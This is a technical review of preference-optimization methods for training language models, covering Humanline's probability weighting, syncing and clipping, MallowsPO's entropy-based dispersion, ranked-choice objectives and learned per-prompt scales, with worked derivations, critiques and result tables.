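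The evidence so far suggests that human parameter values are poor settings for KTO. The human curve, with α = 0.88, is much closer to the straight line that made BBH performance collapse than to KTO's logistic curve. Setting λ_D = 0.5, the closest test of human loss aversion in the class weights, cut BBH to 30.5. Neither test is exact, because Ethayarajh and colleagues didn't train with the original power function and none of their ablations has prospect theory's kink at the reference point. A direct test would add the kink, vary λ from below 1 to above 2, and retune β and the learning rate each time. It should include a task such as toxicity prevention, where avoiding bad answers matters most.

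## Modelling how people misjudge probabilities

KTO leaves out prospect theory's account of how people misjudge probabilities. People give too much weight to rare extreme outcomes and too little to common ones. *Humanline*, by Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, uses this distortion to explain why some training methods beat others, and to design a cheaper one. The method did well in the paper's experiments, but there is little evidence that it works because it imitates human perception.

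### The probability weighting function

Tversky and Kahneman describe the distortion with a function of the true probability p:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

At γ = 1, perceived and true probabilities are equal. Tversky and Kahneman estimated γ = 0.61 for gains. For a 10% chance, 0.1^0.61 is 0.245 and 0.9^0.61 is 0.938. Their sum, raised to the power 1/0.61, is 1.318. A 10% chance therefore feels like 0.245/1.318, or about 19%, and a 90% chance like 0.938/1.318, or about 71%. A 1% chance feels like 5.5%. At γ = 0.61, perceived and true probabilities agree at about 34%.

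The weighting function w applies to ranked outcomes, so people don't overweight every unlikely outcome. For gains, w distorts the probability of getting a given outcome or better. Suppose a gamble pays $100 with probability 10%, $20 with probability 80% and $5 with probability 10%. The $100 prize gets a weight of w(0.1), or 19%. The chance of winning at least $20 is 90%, and w(0.9) is 71%, so the $20 prize gets w(0.9) − w(0.1), or 53%. The $5 prize gets the remaining 29% (all weights are rounded). The best and worst prizes therefore get more weight than their probabilities, while the middle prize gets less. Losses have their own function, which distorts the probability of getting a given outcome or worse.

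### Earlier uses in reinforcement learning

*Cumulative Prospect Theory Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Prashanth, Jie and colleagues, 2015) brought these weights into reinforcement learning and applied them to traffic signals. The method simulates many outcomes, sorts them, and weights each one by the change in w between neighbouring ranks. It needs more samples with the human curve because that curve is so steep near 0 and 1. According to the paper's bound, halving the error takes about 4 times as many samples for a weighting function with a limited slope, and nearly 10 times as many with γ = 0.61.

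*Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning* (Lepel and Barakat, 2024) shows that distorted probabilities can also make it best to act at random. For example, suppose option A pays $1 for certain and option B pays $18 with probability 1%. With γ = 0.61 and value linear in money, A is worth 1 and B is worth 0.99, but tossing a coin to choose between them is worth 1.06. The coin toss is worth more because it halves the chance of winning $18 but only lowers the perceived chance from 5.5% to 3.7%.

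Both papers use a weighting function to distort the probabilities of outcomes that people experience, such as travel times. Lepel and Barakat assume that the designer already knows this function and leave inferring it from human feedback to future work.

### Why data from the current policy might suit human perception

In online training, the policy writes new answers as it learns, and a reward model or a program scores them. In offline training, the policy learns from a fixed set of answers, often written by other models. Online training usually gives better results but costs more.

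Liu and colleagues start, as KTO does, by treating an answer's implied reward as the outcome that a person values. They then assume that people distort the probabilities of these outcomes as they do with money. Let ω be the perceived weights and Q the distribution of outcomes in the training data. The paper proves that

error in perceived utility ≤ (largest absolute value) · √(2 · KL(ω ‖ Q))

so data that closely match what people perceive give nearly the right utility. The perceived weights are a distortion of the policy's own probabilities. The researchers argue that answers sampled from the policy should therefore stay fairly close to them, whereas answers from a much better or much worse model may not.

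The researchers prove the inequality, but they argue only informally for the comparison between online and offline data, using example curves to illustrate it. The comparison can fail. For example, if the policy writes an excellent answer 10% of the time and an ordinary one otherwise, and people perceive the 10% as 19%, an offline dataset with 19% excellent answers would match their perception better than the policy's own answers do. The researchers accept this, and conclude that the source of the data matters less than how well the data match perception. The proof also treats the weights as probabilities that sum to one, which isn't generally true when outcomes include both gains and losses.

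### From rejection sampling to clipping

Rejection sampling turns samples from one distribution into samples from another by discarding some of them. Liu and colleagues want to start with tokens from the reference model and keep a selection that follows the perceived probabilities. To get a simple rule, they make two approximations:

1. Almost no possible answers are more extreme than the ones worth learning from, so the ranking of outcomes drops out and the weight of an answer is w(p).
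2. A long answer has a tiny probability, so the denominator of w(p) is close to 1 and the weight is roughly p^γ. This is a product over tokens, so the rule can treat each token separately.

The resulting rule rejects a token if

π(token) / π₀(token) < M · B

where M is an upper limit on the ratio and B is a random number between 0 and 1. B comes from a Beta distribution with parameters γ and 1 (no relation to the coefficient β). A token with ratio r survives with probability (r/M)^γ. If r is one-tenth of M, the token survives 10% of the time at γ = 1 and 25% of the time at γ = 0.61.

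However, this rule doesn't reproduce the human distortion. If the policy and the reference model are identical, every ratio is 1, so the rule rejects all tokens at the same rate and the accepted tokens follow the policy's true probabilities whatever γ is. The proof raises both models' probabilities to the power γ, but the tokens come from the reference model's undistorted probabilities, so the accepted tokens follow π^γ · π₀^(1−γ), rescaled, which is a blend of the two models.

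The researchers generalise the rule in *humanline sampling*, which also rejects tokens whose ratio is too high and lets both parameters of each Beta distribution vary. Rejected tokens stay in the text to keep it coherent, but they don't contribute to the update.

PPO and GRPO already do something similar. Both compare a token's probability under the policy with its probability under a recent copy, and clip the ratio to a range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. The clipped term contributes no gradient outside that range. To connect the two, the proof gives the Beta distribution the parameters

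c · (1 − ε)/M and c · (1 − (1 − ε)/M)

The average of M · B is then 1 − ε for any c. As c grows, the variance shrinks to zero, so the random threshold becomes fixed at 1 − ε. The same construction gives an upper threshold of 1 + ε, so clipping is a limiting case of humanline sampling.

The theorem is correct, but it shows only that a very flexible family of filters contains clipping, not that clipping has the shape of human misperception. The first parameter of the Beta distribution was originally γ, which is at most 1 in the derivation and about 0.61 in experiments, but in the theorem's limit it grows to infinity. The theorem also covers only the clipped term. PPO and GRPO combine this with an unclipped term, which can let tokens outside the clipping range affect the update.

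### The two changes to training

The practical method is simpler than the theory and doesn't contain γ. It makes two changes to DPO, KTO or GRPO.

**Humanline syncing** copies the policy's weights into the reference model every k steps, after the training code computes the loss and before it updates the policy. At k = 1, the reference model is always one update behind the policy.

**Humanline clipping** limits each token's ratio before it enters the loss. The researchers use a range of −1.5 to 1.5 for the log-ratio, or 0.22 to 4.48 for the ratio itself. GRPO then applies its usual clipping.

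Syncing the reference model changes what the implied reward measures. With a frozen reference model, the implied reward measures all the change since training began, and β limits the total drift. At k = 1, it measures only the latest update. The policy can then move far from where it started in many small steps, and clipping affects a token only if a single update makes it about 4.5 times more or less likely. Implied rewards also tend to stay near zero, away from the flat parts of DPO's and KTO's value functions.

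### Results on instruction following

Liu and colleagues trained Llama3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts. In the offline runs, other models had written the answers. In the online runs, the model being trained wrote eight answers to each prompt, and training used the best and the worst. The reward model ArmoRM scored the answers in both cases. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's on AlpacaEval 2.0, after a correction for length. Uncorrected win rates are in brackets.

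| Training | KTO | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | 17.4 (14.1) | 18.1 (16.1) | 15.5 (12.6) |
| Offline with humanline | 22.2 (14.7) | 24.8 (20.2) | 25.2 (18.1) |
| Online | 22.5 (19.5) | 25.0 (23.0) | 25.1 (18.8) |
| Online with humanline | 22.8 (18.8) | 26.8 (23.6) | 26.1 (21.6) |

With the length correction, online training did 1.3 to 1.6 times as well as offline training, and the humanline changes closed the gap for all three methods. Without the correction, the changes closed about 90% of the gap for GRPO, 60% for DPO and 10% for KTO. The humanline KTO model wrote shorter answers than the online KTO model, averaging 1,407 against 1,744 on the benchmark's length measure. Correcting for length is well justified because judges tend to favour long answers, but the claim that the humanline changes close the gap depends on that correction.

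The comparison with GRPO is also limited because the researchers gave online GRPO only two answers per prompt, to keep the amount of data equal. It therefore learned which answer was better but not by how much, and the researchers acknowledge that this doesn't use GRPO's full potential.

Offline GRPO with humanline took about twice as long as ordinary offline GRPO, while online GRPO took more than 12 times as long. That makes the humanline version over six times faster than online training. The offline runs used answers that other models had already written and ArmoRM had already scored, so the timings exclude that work. The online runs also generated answers and trained in separate steps, whereas large systems often overlap the two.

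### Results on mathematics

For mathematics, the team trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO and rewarded answers mainly for correctness. Ordinary online training sampled new answers at every step. When the team instead sampled 64 times as many answers every 64 steps, the model did significantly worse. Adding the humanline changes closed the gap in rewards within 1,000 steps. After 1,600 steps, the online and humanline models both scored 0.593 ± 0.019 on MATH500, a set of 500 problems.

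The model still generated the same number of answers in this experiment, in larger and less frequent batches, though Chicago Booth's *AI Works Better When It's a Little Bit Human* describes the result as a dramatic reduction in computing needs. Larger batches let generation and training run at the same time, but the researchers leave measuring that saving to future work. The answers were at most 64 steps old, so the experiment doesn't show that humanline GRPO can learn mathematics from a fixed dataset written by other models.

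### What the method needs

Syncing mattered more than clipping in an ablation on instruction following. Clipping without syncing did no better than ordinary offline training, while syncing without clipping closed most of the gap between offline and online training. The exact clipping limits mattered little. Scores across the five ranges tested were between 22.6 and 24.8, with standard errors of about 1.3 points.

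**The best k depends on the task.** On instruction following, performance held up to k = 4 and then declined. On mathematics, the reward collapsed at k = 1, while values from 12 to 24 were stable and still caught up with online training. The researchers blame instability, which they suggest the smaller model made worse. A developer should therefore tune k, along with the learning rate or the limit on gradient size, which may need to change by a factor of 0.1 to 4.

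The data must suit the model. Before training, the researchers ranked the offline answers by their average log-probability per token. The DPO model did significantly worse when trained on the lowest quarter, where the average was below −0.36 (a typical token probability of about 70%). They suggest using this average to check whether a dataset is good enough.

The source of the data also mattered for Gemma2-27B-Instruct trained with DPO. With answers from Llama3-8B, humanline raised the length-corrected win rate from 48.6% to 56.3%. Switching to answers from Gemma2-9B without humanline raised it about as much, to 56.6%. Combining the two raised it to 67.5%, compared with 66.5% for online training. Without the length correction, online training was well ahead of the combination, at 74.2% to 61.4%.

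### Does human perception explain the gains?

The ablation is a problem for the explanation based on distorted probabilities. Only clipping follows from that theory, but most of the gain comes from syncing. Liu and colleagues justify syncing by saying that the standard for judging the policy should change as the policy improves. That is an argument about the reference point, which belongs to the value function, not the weighting function.

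Clipping also seems to work in the opposite direction to human bias. People overweight extreme outcomes, but if the outcome is the implied reward, clipping stops the most extreme tokens, those whose probability has changed most, from contributing to the update. The clipping limits that worked best treat increases and decreases in probability alike on the log scale. The researchers found that clipping did at least as well as the random sampling rule they had derived from perception.

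Nobody has measured how people perceive the probabilities of a model's outputs. The shape of the distortion comes from Tversky and Kahneman's experiments with money gambles. The researchers acknowledge that they are assuming it carries over to model outputs, because measuring perception over such a large space is intractable. Their experiments can't provide this evidence, since a reward model or a program supplied the training signal and GPT-4.1 judged the answers on instruction following. The mathematics result is even harder to explain by perception, because an answer is right or wrong whatever people think of it. The researchers suggest that perception may still matter because models reason in human language, but they don't test this.

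A more ordinary explanation is that syncing keeps the training data influencing the policy. *AsyncWebRL* (2026), which trains agents to use websites, reports that old data can by itself push many tokens outside the clipping range and slow training substantially. Something similar should happen with a frozen reference model, because more ratios leave GRPO's range as the policy moves away, and those tokens can stop contributing. Syncing brings the ratios back towards 1. This fits the findings that offline GRPO needed a much wider clipping range (ε = 0.50 instead of 0.15) and that GRPO gained more from humanline than DPO or KTO did. DPO and KTO have no clipping of their own, but syncing also keeps their examples from losing influence. Under this explanation, clipping serves its usual purpose of guarding against unstable updates. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) describes clipping and masking as ways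 to stop outlying ratios from dominating an update.

Other explanations of online training's advantage fit these results less well. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) argues that fresh answers expose ranking mistakes that fixed comparisons miss. That may be true, but humanline matched online training on the length-corrected measure without any fresh answers.

*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) points to the separate preference model that online versions of DPO use to label new answers. In controlled tests on Pythia models, this preference model judged generated answers more accurately than DPO's implied rewards, although both learned from the same comparisons. Using its predicted probabilities as labels for offline training gave results comparable to online DPO in about 42% less time. But a separate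 preference model can't explain the gap in Liu and colleagues' experiments, where the same reward model scored both the offline and the online answers.

Researchers could test the perceptual explanation by holding syncing constant and comparing filters with different values of γ. If perception matters, a filter with γ near 0.61 should perform better than one with γ = 1, and a γ measured from people judging model outputs should perform better still. Liu and colleagues report no such comparison. They found that humanline helped online training less than offline training, as their theory predicted, but the stability explanation predicts the same result because online training already refreshes its reference model.

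### Replications and replies in 2026

*Humanline* appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. No independent replication or direct reply seems to have followed by December. Chicago Booth calls prospect theory only one possible explanation of the results. It also reports Ethayarajh's remark that GLM-5, a Chinese language model, combines online and humanline alignment.

The technical report *GLM-5* (2026) describes a similar technique. During agent training, the developers ignore any token whose ratio falls outside a set range, and regularly copy the latest weights to the system that generates answers. But the ratio compares the policy with the model that wrote the token, not with a synced reference model. The developers give stability as their reason, compare the technique to an earlier one, IcePop, and don't cite *Humanline*. The report is evidence that this kind of filtering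 is useful in a large system, but it doesn't test whether that usefulness has anything to do with human perception.

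## Letting the level of agreement vary from prompt to prompt

DPO and KTO normally apply the same β to every prompt, although people agree far more on some prompts than on others. Nearly everyone accepts the same answer to "What is the capital of Kentucky?", but people who want to get over a fear may prefer very different advice. *MallowsPO* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives each prompt its own dispersion φ, using Mallows's 1957 model of rankings. A dispersion of 0 means that everyone ranks the answers alike, and 1 means that all rankings are equally likely.

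Comparisons alone can't determine φ for a single prompt, so Chen and colleagues estimate it from the language model's uncertainty about the next token. The main question about the method is whether this uncertainty is closely related to human disagreement.

### The Mallows model with three answers

The Mallows model assumes a central ranking and makes other rankings less likely the further they lie from it:

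P(ranking) = φ^d / Z

Here d is the distance from the central ranking, and Z is the sum of φ^d over all possible rankings. Chen and colleagues use two distances. The squared distance (Spearman's rho) adds up the squared change in each answer's position. The swap count (Kendall's tau) is the number of pairs of answers whose order differs between the two rankings. The table shows both for a central ranking of A, B, C and φ = 0.5.

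| Ranking | Squared distance | Probability | Swap count | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 65.1% | 0 | 38.1% |
| A, C, B | 2 | 16.3% | 1 | 19.0% |
| B, A, C | 2 | 16.3% | 1 | 19.0% |
| C, A, B | 6 | 1.0% | 2 | 9.5% |
| B, C, A | 6 | 1.0% | 2 | 9.5% |
| C, B, A | 8 | 0.3% | 3 | 4.8% |

In the reversed ranking, A and C have each moved two places and B has stayed where it was, so the squared distance is 4 + 0 + 4 = 8. (Chen and colleagues print 4 in their main text, but a table in their appendix has the correct 8.)

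We can't interpret a value of φ without knowing which distance it goes with. With three items and φ = 0.5, 65% of people give the central ranking under the squared distance, but only 38% do under the swap count. Two rankings can also be equally far from the central ranking under one distance but not the other. If the central ranking is A, B, C, D, the rankings B, A, D, C and A, C, D, B both have a swap count of 2, but their squared distances are 4 and 6.

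### Deriving the two objectives

The squared-distance objective, which the paper calls MallowsPO-θ, starts from a rule for choosing between two answers. If A is s places above B in the central ranking, a labeller picks A with probability

σ(c · s), where c = −2 log φ

Suppose a labeller compares every pair this way and starts again whenever the choices don't form a ranking. The rankings that result follow the Mallows model exactly. Under this rule, each answer has a strength of e^(−c · central position), and the probability of a ranking is proportional to the product of the winners' strengths over all pairs. An answer in position k out of n wins n − k comparisons. Taking logarithms gives

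log P(ranking) = c · (sum of position × central position) + constant

The squares of the positions always add up to the same total, so this equals −(c/2) times the squared distance, plus a constant. Since −c/2 is log φ, the probability is proportional to φ^d.

Throwing away inconsistent choices changes the win rates slightly. At φ = 0.5, the rule gives A an 80% chance of beating B, but A is above B in 82% of the rankings in the table. The training objective uses the 80% figure.

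To turn the rule into a loss, Chen and colleagues treat an answer's central position, with a minus sign, as its score. DPO's derivation shows that a difference in scores equals β times the difference in implied rewards, so they can replace s with that quantity:

loss = −log σ( c(x) · β · [implied reward of chosen − implied reward of rejected] )

This is DPO with the log-ratio difference multiplied by c(x) = −2 log φ(x). It reduces to ordinary DPO at φ = 0.61, where c is 1. When people agree more on a prompt, φ is lower and c is larger.

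The swap-count objective, MallowsPO-φ, uses the exact win rate. Suppose A is s places above B, with s − 1 answers in between. If a labeller puts a of those answers above A and b of them below B, this costs a + b swaps, and A can still be above B as long as a + b is at most s − 1. Adding up φ^(a+b) over these cases and dividing by the total for all cases gives

g(s) = (s + 1) / (1 − φ^(s+1)) − s / (1 − φ^s)

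At φ = 0.5, A beats B 67% of the time and beats C 76% of the time, which matches the table. The loss is −log g(β · [implied reward of chosen − implied reward of rejected]). For negative s, g(s) = 1 − g(−s).

The function g jumps at s = 0, from 44% to 56% when φ = 0.5. This doesn't matter in the Mallows model, where two answers can't share a position and s is therefore never zero. But it is a problem in training, which starts with every implied reward, and therefore s, at zero. Chen and colleagues suggest smoothing the jump with a polynomial or replacing g with σ(−s · log φ), which agrees with g at a gap of one place. The second option gives the squared-distance objective with c(x) halved, so changing the distance then has the same effect as changing β.

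### Estimating dispersion from next-token entropy

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The entropy of these probabilities is 0 if the model is certain, and log k if all k tokens are equally likely. Chen and colleagues average the entropy over the tokens of the chosen and rejected answers. If h is this average, their estimate is

c(x) = −φ* · log(h / log k)

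where φ* is a constant that makes the mean of c(x) over the dataset equal to 1.

For example, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has a maximum entropy of 10.8 nats. An average entropy of 2 nats gives −log(2/10.8), or 1.69, and an average of 1 nat gives 2.38. If the mean of these values over the whole dataset is 2, dividing by it gives 0.84 and 1.19.

Rescaling removes the need to tune φ* and keeps the average strength of β the same as in DPO, but it discards information about the overall level of agreement. After rescaling, a dataset of arithmetic questions and a dataset of requests for poems would both have a mean of 1.

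It also leaves little variation in some datasets. On IMDB film reviews, almost all values of c(x) are between 0.8 and 1.2, which corresponds to φ between 0.67 and 0.55. Values for the Anthropic HH dialogues are more spread out and skewed.

### Does the estimate measure human disagreement?

Chen and colleagues tested the entropy formula on artificial rankings drawn from a Mallows model. They treated the top and bottom answers in each ranking as the winner and loser, and found that the entropy of the winners and losers tracked the true dispersion. This is a reasonable test of whether the entropy of people's choices reflects how much they disagree, but it doesn't test next-token entropy, which comes from a language model that may never have seen those choices.

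They also present the spread of their estimates on IMDB and Anthropic HH as evidence that human preferences are dispersed. But the estimates only show how uncertain the model is, so this assumes that the model's uncertainty reflects dispersion in human preferences, which needs testing.

The paper's examples show how uncertainty about the next token can differ from disagreement about which answer is better. One high-dispersion prompt asks for three bullet points on teaching a child to set the dinner table. There are many ways to word this advice, so the next token is hard to predict, but people could still agree on which of two answers is clearer. One low-dispersion prompt is a user's "Thank you for this information", after the assistant had wrongly said that NASA had no current missions. A polite reply is easy to predict, but some people would prefer a correction.

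Length and formatting were common reasons for disagreement in MultiPref, and a model can be confident about every token of an answer that some people find too long. The estimate also depends on the two answers in the data, so replacing them can change φ for the same prompt. Chen and colleagues don't report a direct test, which would compare c(x) with how people's votes split in MultiPref or HelpSteer2.

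### What c(x) does to training

Chen and colleagues' claim that lower dispersion gives preference pairs more weight is true at the start of training, but at the optimum lower dispersion gives them less weight.

Suppose 80% of labellers prefer A to B and β is 0.1. The loss is lowest when σ(c · β · gap) equals 0.8, so the best difference in implied reward is

gap = log(0.8 / 0.2) / (c · β)

At φ = 0.9, c is 0.21 and the best gap is about 66 nats. At φ = 0.3, c is 2.41 and the best gap is 5.8 nats. The slope of the loss at the start of training is c · β/2, which is 0.011 at φ = 0.9 and 0.120 at φ = 0.3. Training therefore pushes harder at first on the prompt with more agreement (φ = 0.3), but ultimately moves the policy much further on the prompt with less (φ = 0.9). Chen and colleagues' theory implies this, because they prove that their objective is equivalent to multiplying the KL penalty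 by c(x).

The result makes sense if φ is correct. When people's rankings vary widely, an 80% majority means that the two answers must be far apart in the central ranking. But the method also treats disagreement as noise to remove. If two answers are next to each other in the central ranking, the higher-ranked one wins 55% of the time at φ = 0.9 and 92% of the time at φ = 0.3. DPO's optimal gaps would be 2.1 and 24 nats, so it would move the policy less on the contested prompt. MallowsPO's optimal gap is 10 nats in both cases. A developer who wants the policy to keep offering both answers when people are divided should prefer DPO's result.

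With one label per pair, every pair looks unanimous, so neither method has a finite optimum if the policy can fit each pair separately. c(x) then determines how fast the gap grows and when it slows down. In the example above, the slope is larger for φ = 0.3 until the gap reaches about 13 nats, then larger for φ = 0.9.

Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, found the same double effect for β, which enters the loss in the same place as c(x). When he trained Qwen3-4B on HelpSteer3, the size of the first gradient was proportional to β to within about 2% over a twenty-fold range. But the final distance from the reference model was greatest at β = 0.002 among the four values compared, with a KL divergence of 0.83 per token, and fell to 0.54 at β = 0.01.

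Kruzhilov explains this by supposing that training on a pair effectively stops when the slope falls below some tolerance τ. The gap at that point is

gap = (1/β) · log(β/τ − 1)

If β is below 2τ, the slope is too small for training to get started. If β is large, the slope soon becomes too small to matter. The gap is widest when β is about 4.6τ. These runs used plain gradient descent. Optimisers such as AdamW partly hide the effect because they adjust the size of each update. However, they adjust the combined update for a batch, so differences in weight between prompts in the same batch should remain.

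### Scaling inside the logistic or weighting the loss

A simpler way to give some prompts more weight is to multiply their loss by c(x):

loss = −c(x) · log σ( β · [implied reward of chosen − implied reward of rejected] )

This has the same slope as MallowsPO at the start of training, but it doesn't change the best gap for any prompt. The table compares the two at β = 0.1.

| | φ = 0.9 | DPO (c = 1) | φ = 0.3 |
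|---|---|---|---|
| Slope at the start, either method | 0.011 | 0.050 | 0.120 |
| Best gap with 80% agreement, scaling inside | 66 nats | 13.9 nats | 5.8 nats |
| Best gap with 80% agreement, weighting the loss | 13.9 nats | 13.9 nats | 13.9 nats |
| Slope at 30 nats, unanimous labels, scaling inside | 0.0073 | 0.0047 | 0.0002 |
| Slope at 30 nats, unanimous labels, weighting the loss | 0.0010 | 0.0047 | 0.0114 |

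Weighting the loss can still affect the result, because all prompts share the same network. If an update improves the policy on one prompt but makes it worse on another, the prompt with more weight has more influence on the result. But weighting favours the same prompts throughout training, whereas scaling inside the logistic favours high-agreement prompts early on and contested prompts later.

Kruzhilov also divides DPO's loss by β, which makes the initial slope the same for every β without moving the optimum. Dividing each prompt's MallowsPO loss by c(x) would do the same across prompts. Comparing that version with MallowsPO and with simple weighting would show whether any benefit comes from the early emphasis on high-agreement prompts or from the different stopping points.

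### Results of the MallowsPO experiments

Chen and colleagues first compared MallowsPO's swap-count objective with DPO on a five-armed bandit, a toy problem with five options that each pay a random reward, using 16 recorded comparisons. There were no prompts and φ was fixed at 0.05, so the experiment tested the shape of the loss, not variation in dispersion. MallowsPO earned more reward for the same KL divergence, especially at low β. It spread probability over several good options, while DPO tended to put all of it on the one that looked best. With so few comparisons, the option that looks best can be the wrong one. Option 1 won five of its six comparisons, but its average reward is 15.5, compared with 16.5 for options 2 and 3.

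In the IMDB task, GPT-2-large had to continue film reviews in a positive tone. The squared-distance objective performed about the same as DPO, which is unsurprising when c(x) is so close to 1. The swap-count objective reached the same accuracy with less KL divergence. As in the bandit problem, the shape of the loss is a more likely explanation for this than variation in dispersion.

The team trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic HH and tested it on the same dataset and two others, with GPT-4 as the judge. The table shows MallowsPO's win rates against DPO.

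| Test dataset | β | Squared distance | Swap count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH | 0.1 | 57.67% | 53.33% |
| Anthropic HH | 0.5 | 50.67% | 54.33% |
| Stack Exchange | 0.1 | 54.36% | 55.78% |
| Stack Exchange | 0.5 | 55.03% | 61.07% |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 0.1 | 53.33% | 54.33% |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 0.5 | 56.00% | 56.67% |

MallowsPO leads in all 12 win rates, but these come from only four MallowsPO models, so they aren't independent. The figures for Anthropic HH and Stanford Human Preferences are all multiples of a third of a percentage point, which is consistent with a test set of 300 prompts. If that was the size, the standard error would be about 3 points, and several of the smaller leads could be due to chance.

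Chen and colleagues report that the advantage is larger on unfamiliar datasets. That is true of three of the four models, but the squared-distance model with β = 0.1 did best on Anthropic HH, where it beat DPO about 70% of the time, averaged over five runs with ArmoRM as the judge.

Llama3-8B-Instruct wrote five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, and ArmoRM picked the best and worst for training. The team also added the dispersion factor to IPO and to SimPO, which replaces the implied reward with the answer's average log-probability per token and needs no reference model. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, with reported standard deviations in brackets.

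| Method | Without dispersion | With dispersion |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 42.55% (0.79) | 43.10% (0.77) |
| IPO | 43.38% (0.84) | 44.73% (0.87) |
| SimPO | 50.04% (0.77) | 51.89% (0.81) |

The gains are 0.55, 1.35 and 1.85 points. If the bracketed figures measure the uncertainty of each score, each gain is less than twice the standard error of the difference, though testing every model on the same questions may make the comparison more precise than this suggests. For the comparison with DPO, the team also trained with 10 random seeds. MallowsPO had a better average and a better best run, and its results varied less.

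Tuning β and the learning rate affected the score much more than modelling dispersion did. Over six combinations of the two settings, DPO's score ranged from 27.42% to 42.55%. MallowsPO scored higher than DPO in five of the six, and its average gain across all six was 0.8 points. The largest gain, 2.23 points, came at the combination where DPO scored lowest.

These results can't show that modelling human disagreement helps, because the preference labels came from a single reward model. If c(x) improves training here, it must do so for another reason, such as changing how fast the policy learns from predictable and unpredictable text. Shuffling the values of c(x) among the prompts would test whether it matters which prompt gets which value. Chen and colleagues don't report this test, and they leave explaining why MallowsPO outperforms DPO to future work.

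### Training on ranked choices

Annotators often rank several answers, but most training methods reduce each ranking to pairs. *Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) proposes ranked choice preference optimization (RCPO), a general framework for training on the best answer or the top few from a larger set. One of its two main versions uses a Mallows model. The other uses the multinomial logit model, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two answers and has no dispersion parameter.

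The Mallows version, Mallows-RMJ, uses a distance called the reverse major index. This distance is based on whether each pair of neighbouring answers in a person's ranking is in the same order as in the central ranking, with more weight on disagreements near the top. This makes the choice probabilities simple. Given two answers, people choose the one higher in the central ranking with probability 1 / (1 + φ), however far apart the two are in that ranking. In a larger set, each step down the central ranking multiplies the probability of being chosen by φ. With five answers and φ = 0.5, people choose the best one 52% of the time, and the others 26%, 13%, 6% and 3%.

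For a single pair, the likelihood therefore depends only on whether the policy puts the two answers in the right order. A wrong order adds −log φ(x) to the loss, and a right order adds nothing. Gradient methods can't train on such a step, so Tang and Feng replace it with a smooth curve:

loss = −log φ(x) · σ( −β · [implied reward of chosen − implied reward of rejected] )

Tang and Feng multiply the loss by the dispersion term instead of putting it inside the logistic function. They estimate the term with the same entropy formula as MallowsPO, averaged over all the answers in the set.

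The smooth curve is flat at both ends, like KTO's, so it gives little weight to pairs that the policy gets badly wrong. It also has no finite optimum, even when people disagree. If 80% of labellers prefer A, widening the gap in A's favour always lowers the average loss. Dispersion in RCPO can therefore change how much weight a prompt gets, but it doesn't set a gap at which training on that prompt should stop.

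Tang and Feng trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts, and a reward model ranked five answers to each prompt. The table shows win rates judged by GPT-4.1-mini on AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical problems.

| Training | AlpacaEval, length-corrected | AlpacaEval, uncorrected | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.24% | 40.24% | 32.6% |
| SimPO | 44.15% | 38.84% | 33.5% |
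| Mallows-RMJ, pairs | 39.33% | 48.71% | 36.5% |
| Mallows-RMJ, top two of five | 41.95% | 53.01% | 37.2% |
| Multinomial logit, top two of five | 40.12% | 47.69% | 35.8% |

Mallows-RMJ's large lead on AlpacaEval almost disappears after the length correction, which suggests that much of it came from longer answers. The lead on Arena-Hard also depends on the judge. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, DPO scored 25.9% and the top-two version 25.8%, though the version trained on pairs reached 27.4%. Results on other models were mixed. The top-two version had a higher length-corrected score than DPO on Mistral-7B (29.57% against 23.32%) but a lower one on Gemma-2-9B (55.64% against 58.01%).

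The evidence for keeping rankings whole is better. When the team split the top-two rankings into all the pairs they implied and trained DPO on them, the length-corrected score fell to 33.02%, and training took 11.5 hours instead of 3.5. But ranking the top three or four of five answers did no better on AlpacaEval than ranking the top two.

None of this shows whether the dispersion weight matters, because Mallows-RMJ also differs from DPO in the shape of its loss, and Tang and Feng report no run with the weight held constant.

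### Learning a scale for each prompt

Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, learn the scale from preference data instead of from entropy. Their labels record how strongly people preferred an answer, from 1 to 3. In the main version, the loss for a preference of strength m is

loss = −log σ( (β · [implied reward of chosen − implied reward of rejected] − m) / q(x) )

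The scale q(x) plays the role of 1/c(x). A large q(x) makes the loss less sensitive to the gap, but it doesn't change the gap at which the policy meets the required margin, because the formula subtracts m before dividing by q(x).

The margins provide a fixed unit that ordinary comparisons lack, so they can sometimes determine the scale. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, each with strength 1. No fixed scores for the three answers could produce those margins, because the first two imply that A beats C by 2. Khorasani and colleagues prove that the scale is identifiable if and only if the margins conflict in this way, provided that the values inside the logistic are known. If the strengths were 1, 1 and 2, any scale would fit. A single pair can't identify the scale either, and 22,112 of the 22,756 HelpSteer3 prompts had only one pair. Only 12 prompts met the condition.

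The team therefore estimates the scale q(x) with a small network that shares information across prompts. They first train five pilot policies, each on four-fifths of the prompts, and use each one to measure the implied-reward gaps on the remaining fifth. The network then learns to predict a larger scale for prompts where the pilots tend to fall short of the margin. Its predictions are restricted to values between 0.5 and 2, with a geometric mean of 1.

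Khorasani and colleagues don't claim that q(x) recovers the noise in people's labels. A pilot can fall short because people disagreed, because the task was hard, or because the prompt was unclear. Differences in answer length can also create apparent differences in scale, so the best-performing version divides each implied reward by the number of tokens.

They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the learned scale and with a constant one, keeping the margins and the length correction in both. On 800 HelpSteer3 prompts judged by a reward model, the learned-scale policy had a 65.31% win rate against DPO, compared with 56.56% for the constant-scale policy. Its win rate directly against the constant-scale policy was 57.69% (95% interval 54.31% to 61.00%). On AlpacaEval, the learned scale raised the length-corrected win rate from 17.83% to 21.62%.

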